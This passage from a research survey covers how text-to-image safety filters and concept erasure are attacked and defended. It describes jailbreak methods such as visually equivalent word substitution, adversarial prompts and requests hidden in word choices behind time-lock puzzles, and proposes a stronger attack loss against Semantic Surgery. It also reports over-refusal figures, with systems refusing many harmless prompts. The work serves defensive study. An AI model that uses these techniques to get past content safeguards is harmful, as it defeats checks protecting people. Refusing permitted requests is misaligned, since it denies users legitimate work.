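On GPT-Image-2, more prompts got through, but a smaller share of those succeeded. The percentages correspond to 42 images from 45 prompts, with 12 or 18 successes depending on the detector. Five older attacks also got between 78% and 100% of their prompts through. MMA-Diffusion's text attack produced an image every time, but MHSC classified none of them as unsafe at the first attempt. Getting an image from this service is therefore weak evidence that an attack succeeded. The service may have softened the requests, as DALL·E 3's rewriting step did, or the prompts may no longer have conveyed the concept. Li and colleagues report no results for the original prompts, so it is unclear how many would have worked unchanged. Under Q16, their attack succeeded on two more prompts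 than the best older attack.

Before the search begins, Li and colleagues screen possible changes against their definition of the discrepancy and keep the promising ones. Without this screening, the average ASR-4 fell from 29.2% to 25.7% under MHSC and from 33.3% to 28.8% under Q16. The effect is modest, but the comparison understates how much the discrepancy contributes to the attack's success, because the search still rewarded low risk and high similarity.

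### Harmless words for a forbidden picture

A filter can also fail without misreading anything. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, replace a banned phrase $b$ with a substitute $s$ that means something else but looks much the same in a picture:

$$\text{Sim}\big(\mathcal{P}(b), \mathcal{P}(s)\big) \approx 1, \qquad \text{Sim}\big(\mathcal{S}(b), \mathcal{S}(s)\big) \ll 1$$

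$\mathcal{P}$ stands for how a thing looks to people and $\mathcal{S}$ for what the words mean.

A filter that handled language better would detect that "wild horse with black and white stripes" describes a zebra. A user of the service that forbids zebras could instead ask for a donkey painted with black and white stripes. A filter that passes this prompt has interpreted it correctly, since it describes a donkey, but most people might still take the animal in the picture for a zebra.

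Whether a prompt produces a forbidden image can depend on the seed, which sets the starting noise. Suppose zebras are forbidden, and 40 of every 100 images from one prompt pass for a zebra while the other 60 plainly show a painted donkey. The filter has to decide before the system draws the noise. Blocking the prompt stops 60 harmless pictures, while allowing it lets through 40 forbidden ones. Using a larger language model doesn't help, because the text doesn't determine which image will appear. Only a check on the finished image could separate the two cases, and sometimes that fails too. Mustafa and colleagues describe prompts that combine a harmless story with a potentially harmful action, where the picture only implies the harm and may pass an image filter.

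A word list doesn't help either. Huang and colleagues point out that adding harmless phrases to the list would block ordinary requests. To block the painted-donkey prompt, the service would have to refuse requests for donkeys or stripes.

The paper's method uses a language model to find the risky words and suggest substitutes, which takes about 5.5 seconds per prompt, compared with half an hour for MMA-Diffusion. In a 2024 test with 1,000 prompts from GPT-4, the share that got through on DALL·E 3 ranged from 60.5% for pornography to 98.0% for illegal activity. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they measure only whether a prompt passed. On Stable Diffusion XL, every method in the paper's main comparison scored 100%.

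Li and colleagues later ran the same method on their six local systems and checked the images. On average, 49% of its prompts passed the filter and 21% succeeded, according to both detectors. The remaining images counted as failures for the attacker, but the detectors may have been right to label some of them harmless, for example if they showed a painted donkey.

Some developers decide that a resemblance is acceptable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for *InGuard*, a set of safeguards from Alibaba. The benchmark restricts five cartoon characters, including Doraemon, a round blue robot cat, but it also contains descriptions of lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, and counts these as harmless. Under this policy, a filter that blocks the lookalike is wrong, even if the picture closely resembles Doraemon. Another company could reasonably choose to restrict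 lookalikes too, in which case the filter should block the prompt.

### Larger language models and shared encoders

Some evidence suggests that these filters are too weak and that a good language model would recognise what the attacker is after. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge their prompts, it missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. It still caught more than half of the rewritten prompts, probably because the rest of the sentence often revealed the attacker's purpose. But they didn't measure how many harmless prompts GPT-4o would have flagged under the same instructions.

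ShieldGemma, the filter built on a language model, was harder for Li and colleagues' own attack to pass than the small classifier. Their results for the older attacks are less encouraging:

| Attack | Past the text classifier (%) | Past ShieldGemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 75.33 | 49.33 |
| Huang and colleagues | 60.67 | 37.33 |
| DACA | 34.00 | 59.33 |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.33 | 32.67 |
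| U3-Attack (ready-made paraphrases) | 14.67 | 13.33 |
| MMA-Diffusion (text) | 2.67 | 32.00 |

Each filter let through about 37% on average, but the language model filter did better against some attacks and much worse against others.

This suggests running both kinds of filter together. When Li and colleagues tuned their prompts against a classifier alone, 80.00% passed the target's classifier but only 10.67% passed ShieldGemma. An attacker who expects both filters can prepare for both, as the full method does, but then fewer prompts pass the classifier. Li and colleagues didn't test the two filters in sequence.

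OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much a prompt check misses in a large commercial service. OpenAI ran difficult prompts through the generator and collected the 685 images that its grader judged to break the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of them. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the figure was 47.8%. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so forbidden images were much rarer, and the remaining ones probably came from prompts whose purpose was harder to recognise. The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes. OpenAI gives no separate results for the language-model checks in Images 2.5.

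Another possible fix is to have the filter use the generator's own text encoder $\tau$. For a prompt $x$, the filter's score is then some function $f(\tau(x))$, and the chance that the generator draws a zebra is $h(\tau(x))$. Both now split the prompt into the same tokens, but an attacker can still look for a prompt whose embedding makes $f$ low and $h$ high. To rule this out, $f$ would have to be high wherever $h$ is high, including for strange prompts that nobody used in training, and a developer can only learn the value of $h$ for those prompts by generating images.

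The filter may also use less of the embedding than the generator does. *SafeGuider* (2025) classifies a prompt using only one of the 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder produces. Wang and colleagues average the token vectors into one. The generator's denoiser receives all the vectors separately through its cross-attention layers.

Sharing the encoder seems to help with ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues attached small classifiers to the text encoders of five recent generators and compared them with two separate text filters.

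| | Separate filters | Classifiers on the generator's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sexual content (%) | 89.2–90.7 | 93.0–93.8 |
| Harmless prompts flagged as risky (%) | 8.0–13.1 | 3.8–6.6 |

The generators' encoders are language models with billions of parameters, though, while the separate filters have fewer than 300 million, so the gain may come from the encoder's size rather than from the filter sharing it with the generator. The prompts also weren't adversarial, and Wang and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial rewriting for future work.

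In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors across five generators and eight collections of prompts, including adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. They set every detector to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and measured how many risky ones it caught. A separate text classifier caught 25% on average. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, two filters that work on the generator's text embeddings, caught between 40% and 43%. Sharing the encoder therefore helped considerably, but these filters still missed more than half of the risky prompts.

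Filters also miss prompts that aren't attacks. One collection contains real users' prompts, many of which only hint at nudity. In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text classifier caught 11% of these prompts, Latent Guard 20% and GuardT2I 50%.

The method that Li, Wu and colleagues propose caught 92% to 96% on average, but it isn't a prompt filter in the usual sense, since it waits until the generator has started. Guided sampling already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt, and the detector uses the difference between the two sets of internal activations:

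$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

At step $t$, $H_t^{p}$ are the activations with the prompt and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ are those without it. A linear classifier receives summaries of $D_t$ from steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and makes one decision after step 15. This narrows the discrepancy between the detector and the generator because the detector measures how the generator has responded to the prompt. It should therefore be harder to hide a concept from the detector while keeping it clear to the generator. However, the attackers hadn't prepared for this detector. The test also counts every prompt in a risky collection as one to catch, whether or not it leads to a forbidden image, so the detector gets credit for flagging attacks that would have failed anyway.

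### False refusals

A filter can catch more attacks by refusing more prompts, including harmless ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *OVERT* using harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a picture of James Bond's driving record. They ran 1,800 of these and 1,785 harmful prompts on four generators, one of them through two interfaces.

| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused or answered with a harmless image (%) |
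|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 82.5 |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL·E 3's developer interface was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its language-model text filter. A filter that understands prompts better can therefore reduce both kinds of error. The version in ChatGPT, which they suspect uses the same filters with stricter settings, scored 15 percentage points higher on safety than the developer interface. However, it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts, including 88% of those about individuals' privacy.

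Some of these refusals came from image filters rather than prompt filters. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had only an image filter in this test, and Cheng and colleagues attribute FLUX1.1 Pro's refusals to one too. The companies have since released newer models.

Some refusals had little to do with harm. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. It rejected a scene about smuggling in a video game but accepted a realistic version of the same scene. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword the harmless prompts, refusals on this subject fell to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. An honest user who rewords a refused request may therefore get a different picture from the one they wanted.

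On Stable Diffusion 3.5, 10.8% of the harmless prompts also led to an image that at least two of three AI judges rated harmful. A prompt filter that correctly classified the text of these prompts as harmless would have let them all through.

A detector that rarely flags harmless everyday prompts can still often flag harmless borderline ones. Li, Wu and colleagues also tested their detectors on 1,600 harmless borderline prompts from Cheng and colleagues. The separate text classifier wrongly flagged 38.4% of them. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I flagged 32.5%, Latent Guard 16.4% and the detector that uses the denoiser 5.3%. The trainable detectors had the advantage of 200 practice prompts from the same benchmark.

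Wrongly blocking even 5% of harmless prompts is a lot for a large service. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

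## Can better filters or concept erasure close the gap?

A prompt filter has to predict from the text what the generator will draw, whereas an image filter checks the picture itself. An image filter's success therefore depends on how well it recognises the forbidden content, not on how the prompt is worded or how the attacker found it.

### How accurate are image filters?

In 2025, *JailbreakDiffBench* tested image filters on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators, with labels from human annotators.

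| Image filter | Harmful images caught (%) | Harmless images flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 2.9 | 92.0 |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5 | 4.2 | 75.7 |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9 | 4.1 | 72.8 |
| Q16 | 41.0 | 6.4 | 68.6 |
| Microsoft Azure's tool | 21.4 | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| OpenAI's public moderation tool | 4.0 | 0.3 | 54.2 |

A filter that passed every picture would score 52.5% on this collection, so OpenAI's public tool was barely better than no filter. GPT-4o scored far higher than the rest but still missed about one harmful picture in seven. Some of these filters are also slow. LlavaGuard took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 for the Multihead Detector.

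Several studies cited in earlier sections used Q16 to count successful attacks. Because Q16 misses more than half of all harmful pictures, it probably missed some successful attacks in those studies.

The benchmark then combined two filters, with GPT-4o-mini checking prompts and the Multihead Detector checking images, and ran five attacks with 400 prompts on seven generators. According to human annotators, between 0% and 8.25% of the prompts produced a harmful picture that passed both filters. Two attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language got past both filters about half the time, but few of the resulting pictures were harmful. Their pass rates hardly varied between generators, which suggests that the prompt filter blocked most of the attempts that failed. The benchmark gives no success rates without filters, so some of the five attacks may have been weak even without them, and none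 was designed to beat this pair of filters.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Monitoring queries and suspending accounts can stop an attacker who needs many attempts. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) measure how hard a picture is to obtain by the number of requests it takes. If each request independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker needs 149 requests for a 95% chance of success. Suspending the account after 20 requests cuts that chance to 33%. But an attacker who has prepared a prompt offline that works half the time needs only five requests to reach 95%. Query limits would hardly affect this attacker, or a user of TYPO, which needed fewer than three queries on average against GPT-Image-2.

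A good text filter is a better defence against many of the prompts that attackers build offline, because their strange strings of tokens make them easy to detect. In the combined test, fewer than 1% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts got past the filters. GPT-4o-mini recognised 98.5% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, and 87.9% after non-dictionary words were removed. A word list caught only 13% of either set.

### Training the model against attacks

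Concept erasure has to work even when a prompt gets past every filter. Ordinary erasure trains the model on a limited set of texts about the concept, and Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, explain why this leaves it open to attack. Let $P(x)$ be how often users send prompt $x$, and let $h(c)$ again be the chance that embedding $c$ leads to a zebra. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,h(\tau(x)) \;\le\; \max_c h(c)$$

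The left side is the share of all images that show a zebra. Suppose users send 1,000 prompts equally often, and the model draws a zebra 90% of the time for one of them and never for the rest. The left side is then 0.09%, but an attacker who finds that one prompt succeeds 90% of the time. A defender therefore has to reduce the maximum on the right, and the embedding that produces this maximum changes whenever the model changes.

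Adversarial training deals with this by running an attack during the erasure itself. AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternates between two steps. First, it freezes the model's current weights, $\theta$, and looks for an input that makes the model behave as the original model did when asked for a zebra:

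$$c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_e) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $c_e$ is the embedding for "zebra" and $\theta^*$ are the original weights. The search takes 30 gradient steps and adjusts a single made-up token in front of the prompt. Second, the method updates the weights so that this input no longer works:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{c_r}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_r) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

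The first term is the ESD training loss, applied to the input that the attack has just found. The second term penalises changes to the model's response to harmless prompts $c_r$, such as "a photo of a dog", and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The two steps repeat 1,000 times, with each attack run against the latest version of the model.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes when the erased concept is nudity. A lower FID means better images.

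| Method | Part of the model trained | UnlearnDiffAtk's success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks during training | Denoiser | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| The same, with harmless prompts added | Denoiser | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Training the denoiser against attacks made it more resistant but damaged its pictures. Adding harmless prompts to the training repaired the pictures but removed most of the resistance. Training the text encoder instead, as AdvUnlearn does, gave a much better compromise. When the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 2% against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD. When it was churches, the rates were 6% and 60%.

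However, FID can miss narrower damage. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, models often failed to draw a person at all after AdvUnlearn had erased nudity.

AdvUnlearn's training takes about 79 seconds per round on one graphics processor, or 22 hours for 1,000 rounds. A version with a one-step attack takes about three and a half hours but lets UnlearnDiffAtk succeed 28.87% of the time. Farashah and colleagues' method needs only seconds because it doesn't search for attacks. A developer can move AdvUnlearn's trained text encoder to a related model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20%, but in DreamShaper, which is less closely related, it cut the rate only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

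AdvUnlearn is weaker against attackers who aren't limited to text. Zhang and colleagues found that concept inversion, which inserts a learned word vector, succeeded against it 39.44% of the time for nudity and 48% for parachutes. AdvUnlearn's training also used an attack on free vectors, but that attack ran for far fewer steps than concept inversion, which learns its vector from several pictures.

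Kim and Qi describe RACE, the method in *R.A.C.E* (2024), as training the denoiser against attacks. According to *SuMa* (2025), concept inversion still works against both RACE and AdvUnlearn. STEREO resists concept inversion but lowers image quality, and in Lu and colleagues' tests its models generated unrelated objects correctly only about half the time.

That drawback may be avoidable. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) repeated two of Lu and colleagues' tests with a new method, HiRM-S. The erased object reappeared in 9.4% of images when the model completed a partly generated image and in 7.0% when the testers added noise during sampling. The model still drew unrelated objects correctly 81.1% of the time. These results come from the method's developers, and neither test involves searching for an adversarial input.

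### Removing the concept from the embedding

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, leave the weights alone and change the embedding of each prompt before the denoiser receives it. They begin with a direction for the concept, $\Delta = \tau(\text{"zebra"}) - \tau(\text{""})$, and measure how far the prompt's embedding $c$ points that way. A steep curve turns this into a score between 0 and 1, and the method then subtracts the concept in proportion:

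$$\alpha = \cos(c, \Delta), \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)/w}}, \qquad c' = c - \hat\rho\,\Delta$$

The threshold $\beta$ depends on the kind of concept, and $w$ is 0.02. If $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, the method leaves the embedding unchanged. For example, with $\beta = -0.12$, a prompt with $\alpha = -0.06$ gets a $\hat\rho$ of 0.95 and loses nearly the whole concept, while a prompt with $\alpha = -0.18$ gets 0.05 and is not changed.

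This works well on ordinary prompts. When Xiong and colleagues erased ten everyday objects one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, paraphrased requests brought the object back 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for UCE. Unrelated objects were almost unaffected. The calculation adds about a tenth of a second per image.

The method also resisted attacks well. Of 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts, 1.05% succeeded against it, compared with 3.95% against MACE and 78.68% against Safe Latent Diffusion. The white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, had a 0% success rate.

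The meaning of the 0% depends on whether the attack was adapted to the defence. An attack that ignores the score selects tokens that strongly suggest a zebra, which are the tokens that trigger the subtraction. Ring-A-Bell is an extreme case because its concept vector probably points in nearly the same direction that the defence measures.

Xiong and colleagues say they adapted UnlearnDiffAtk and describe their version as a gradient-based search that takes the model into account. Even a search that includes the defence can fail because the gradient is too small, rather than because the defence is robust. The slope of the score is $\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)/w$, which is 12.5 at the threshold but only about 0.002 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 above it. The gradient then contains almost no information about how to lower the score. Chin and colleagues met this problem, known as obfuscated gradients, with Safe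 Latent Diffusion.

A stronger test would give the attack an explicit reason to stay below the threshold. With $E(c)$ for UnlearnDiffAtk's prediction error and a weight $\mu$, its loss could be

$$E(c) + \mu\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \beta)$$

If a thorough search with this loss also failed, the 0% would be much stronger evidence. Xiong and colleagues give no white-box results for other defences either, so it is hard to tell how strong their version of the attack was.

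Xiong and colleagues argue that any embedding that makes the model draw a concept must also have a high score for it, so an attack cannot produce the concept while keeping the score low. One of their own examples counts against this. After they erased trees, the prompt "a road" had a low score for trees, as it should, but the model still drew trees along the road. An optional second stage catches such cases by running a detector on the picture and repeating the process with the concept removed, but they ran the attack tests without it.

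They also prove a bound on how often an erased concept can return. The proof assumes that prompts with and without the concept nearly always fall on opposite sides of the threshold. They checked this assumption on prompts from an automatic generator, but an attacker deliberately looks for prompts that violate it.

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* recommends that evaluators search adaptively for failures instead of using a fixed set of prompts, and that claims of robustness specify the attacker. By that standard, there is good evidence that Semantic Surgery resists existing text attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but whether it resists an attacker who knows how the score works is still an open question. Even against such an attacker, a provider can log every prompt with a high score, which could expose a prompt from an offline search the first time someone submits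 it.

### A theorem about prompt filters

Some researchers doubt that any prompt filter can be guaranteed to work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a sender can make quickly but that anyone else can solve only by a long calculation that can't be split up and run in parallel. The version Ball and colleagues use is

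$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes. Without them, the only known way to get the answer is to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times. The sender knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. That takes two squarings instead of ten. With very large primes and a large $t$, the difference becomes enormous.

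In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random bits, which the sender hides in the word choices of an innocent text. If the text could equally well mention a dog or a cat, "dog" can stand for 0 and "cat" for 1. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the text from an ordinary one about pets.

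The theorem also requires a large variety of innocent prompts, or there would be too few choices to hide anything in. Two related theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for the attacker to use. Another theorem, on filters that rewrite prompts, shows that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too.

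None of this proves that the filter on any given image service fails. The theorem establishes that a vulnerable model exists, and Ball and colleagues built theirs for the purpose. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, but note that some attacks in cryptography looked equally artificial before criminals used them. Nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion solves puzzles hidden in its prompts, and its text encoder does too little computation to perform a long series of squarings. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that use as much computation as the generator, or filters that read the generator's internal activations.

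The proof applies even less directly to image filters. Ball and colleagues' separate theorem about checking outputs concerns harm that is difficult to judge, such as a business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. This is usually the case for a zebra, but may not be for harmful instructions written inside a picture.

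Ball and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, no method of building fast prompt filters can work for every possible model. This result is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

### The case for and against layers

Critics object that filters sit outside the model and leave its abilities intact. Kim and Qi present erasure as a way to prevent unwanted pictures at the source. The objection is decisive for open models, whose users can delete the filters, but weaker for closed services, whose customers can't remove them and have to find a prompt that gets through. Erasure doesn't fully answer the objection, since learned words have brought back concepts from many erased models.

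Defenders of filters reply that several layers make attacks harder, stop casual misuse and are easy to update. There is good evidence that layers make attacks harder. In the test by Wen and colleagues, adding a second and third filter raised the average number of random paraphrases an attacker needed from about 8 to 250. On casual misuse, Pham and colleagues concede that even the erasure methods they defeated protect against openly offensive prompts, and few of OpenAI's difficult test prompts led to a forbidden image. The evidence on updates is only suggestive. SneakyPrompt succeeded with more than half of its prompts on DALL·E 2 in 2023 and with less than 1% on DALL·E 3 in one 2026 test, but the two tests used different prompts.

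TYPO is the main evidence against relying on layered defenses. It succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-Image-2, which has several layers of defense, at a cost of a few cents. Adding layers multiplies the difficulty of an attack only if the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker looks for inputs that all of them miss.

The figures from *JailbreakDiffBench* show both effects. GPT-4o-mini caught 84.0% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent of those of the GPT-4o image filter, the pair would miss only

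$$0.160 \times 0.136 \approx 0.022$$

or about 2% of harmful requests, assuming that each one would produce a harmful picture. But the pair would also block about 16% of harmless requests. Real errors probably overlap, because borderline content is hard for both filters, so the true share of misses would be higher.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

If a model had never learned a concept, such as what a zebra looks like, an attacker would have nothing to recover. Creţu and colleagues tested the proposal to remove pictures of children from training data so that a model can't produce child sexual abuse imagery. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for that imagery.

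The best of more than 20 detectors found 94% of the relevant pictures and wrongly flagged 35% of the others. In a training set of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions. Models trained on the filtered data produced the stand-in less often, but a user needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of getting it. Filtering likewise reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0 without eliminating it.

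To see what perfect filtering would achieve, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They prompted the model with its name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. Perfect filtering therefore seems to protect a closed model well if the operator doesn't let customers train it further, but it doesn't protect an open one.

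A developer also has to decide what to remove. Models can combine concepts they learned separately, so one trained on pictures of horses and stripes might draw a passable zebra. Removing every component concept is safer, but the model loses more of its other abilities. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model that couldn't draw people at all because its developers had removed every picture of a person. On one of the two datasets, their own filtering also made the model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had contained children.

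Providers have to filter training data before training, so the filtering is hard to correct later. A provider that decides to forbid another concept can update a safety filter or edit the model within hours, but removing the concept from the training data requires training a new model from scratch.
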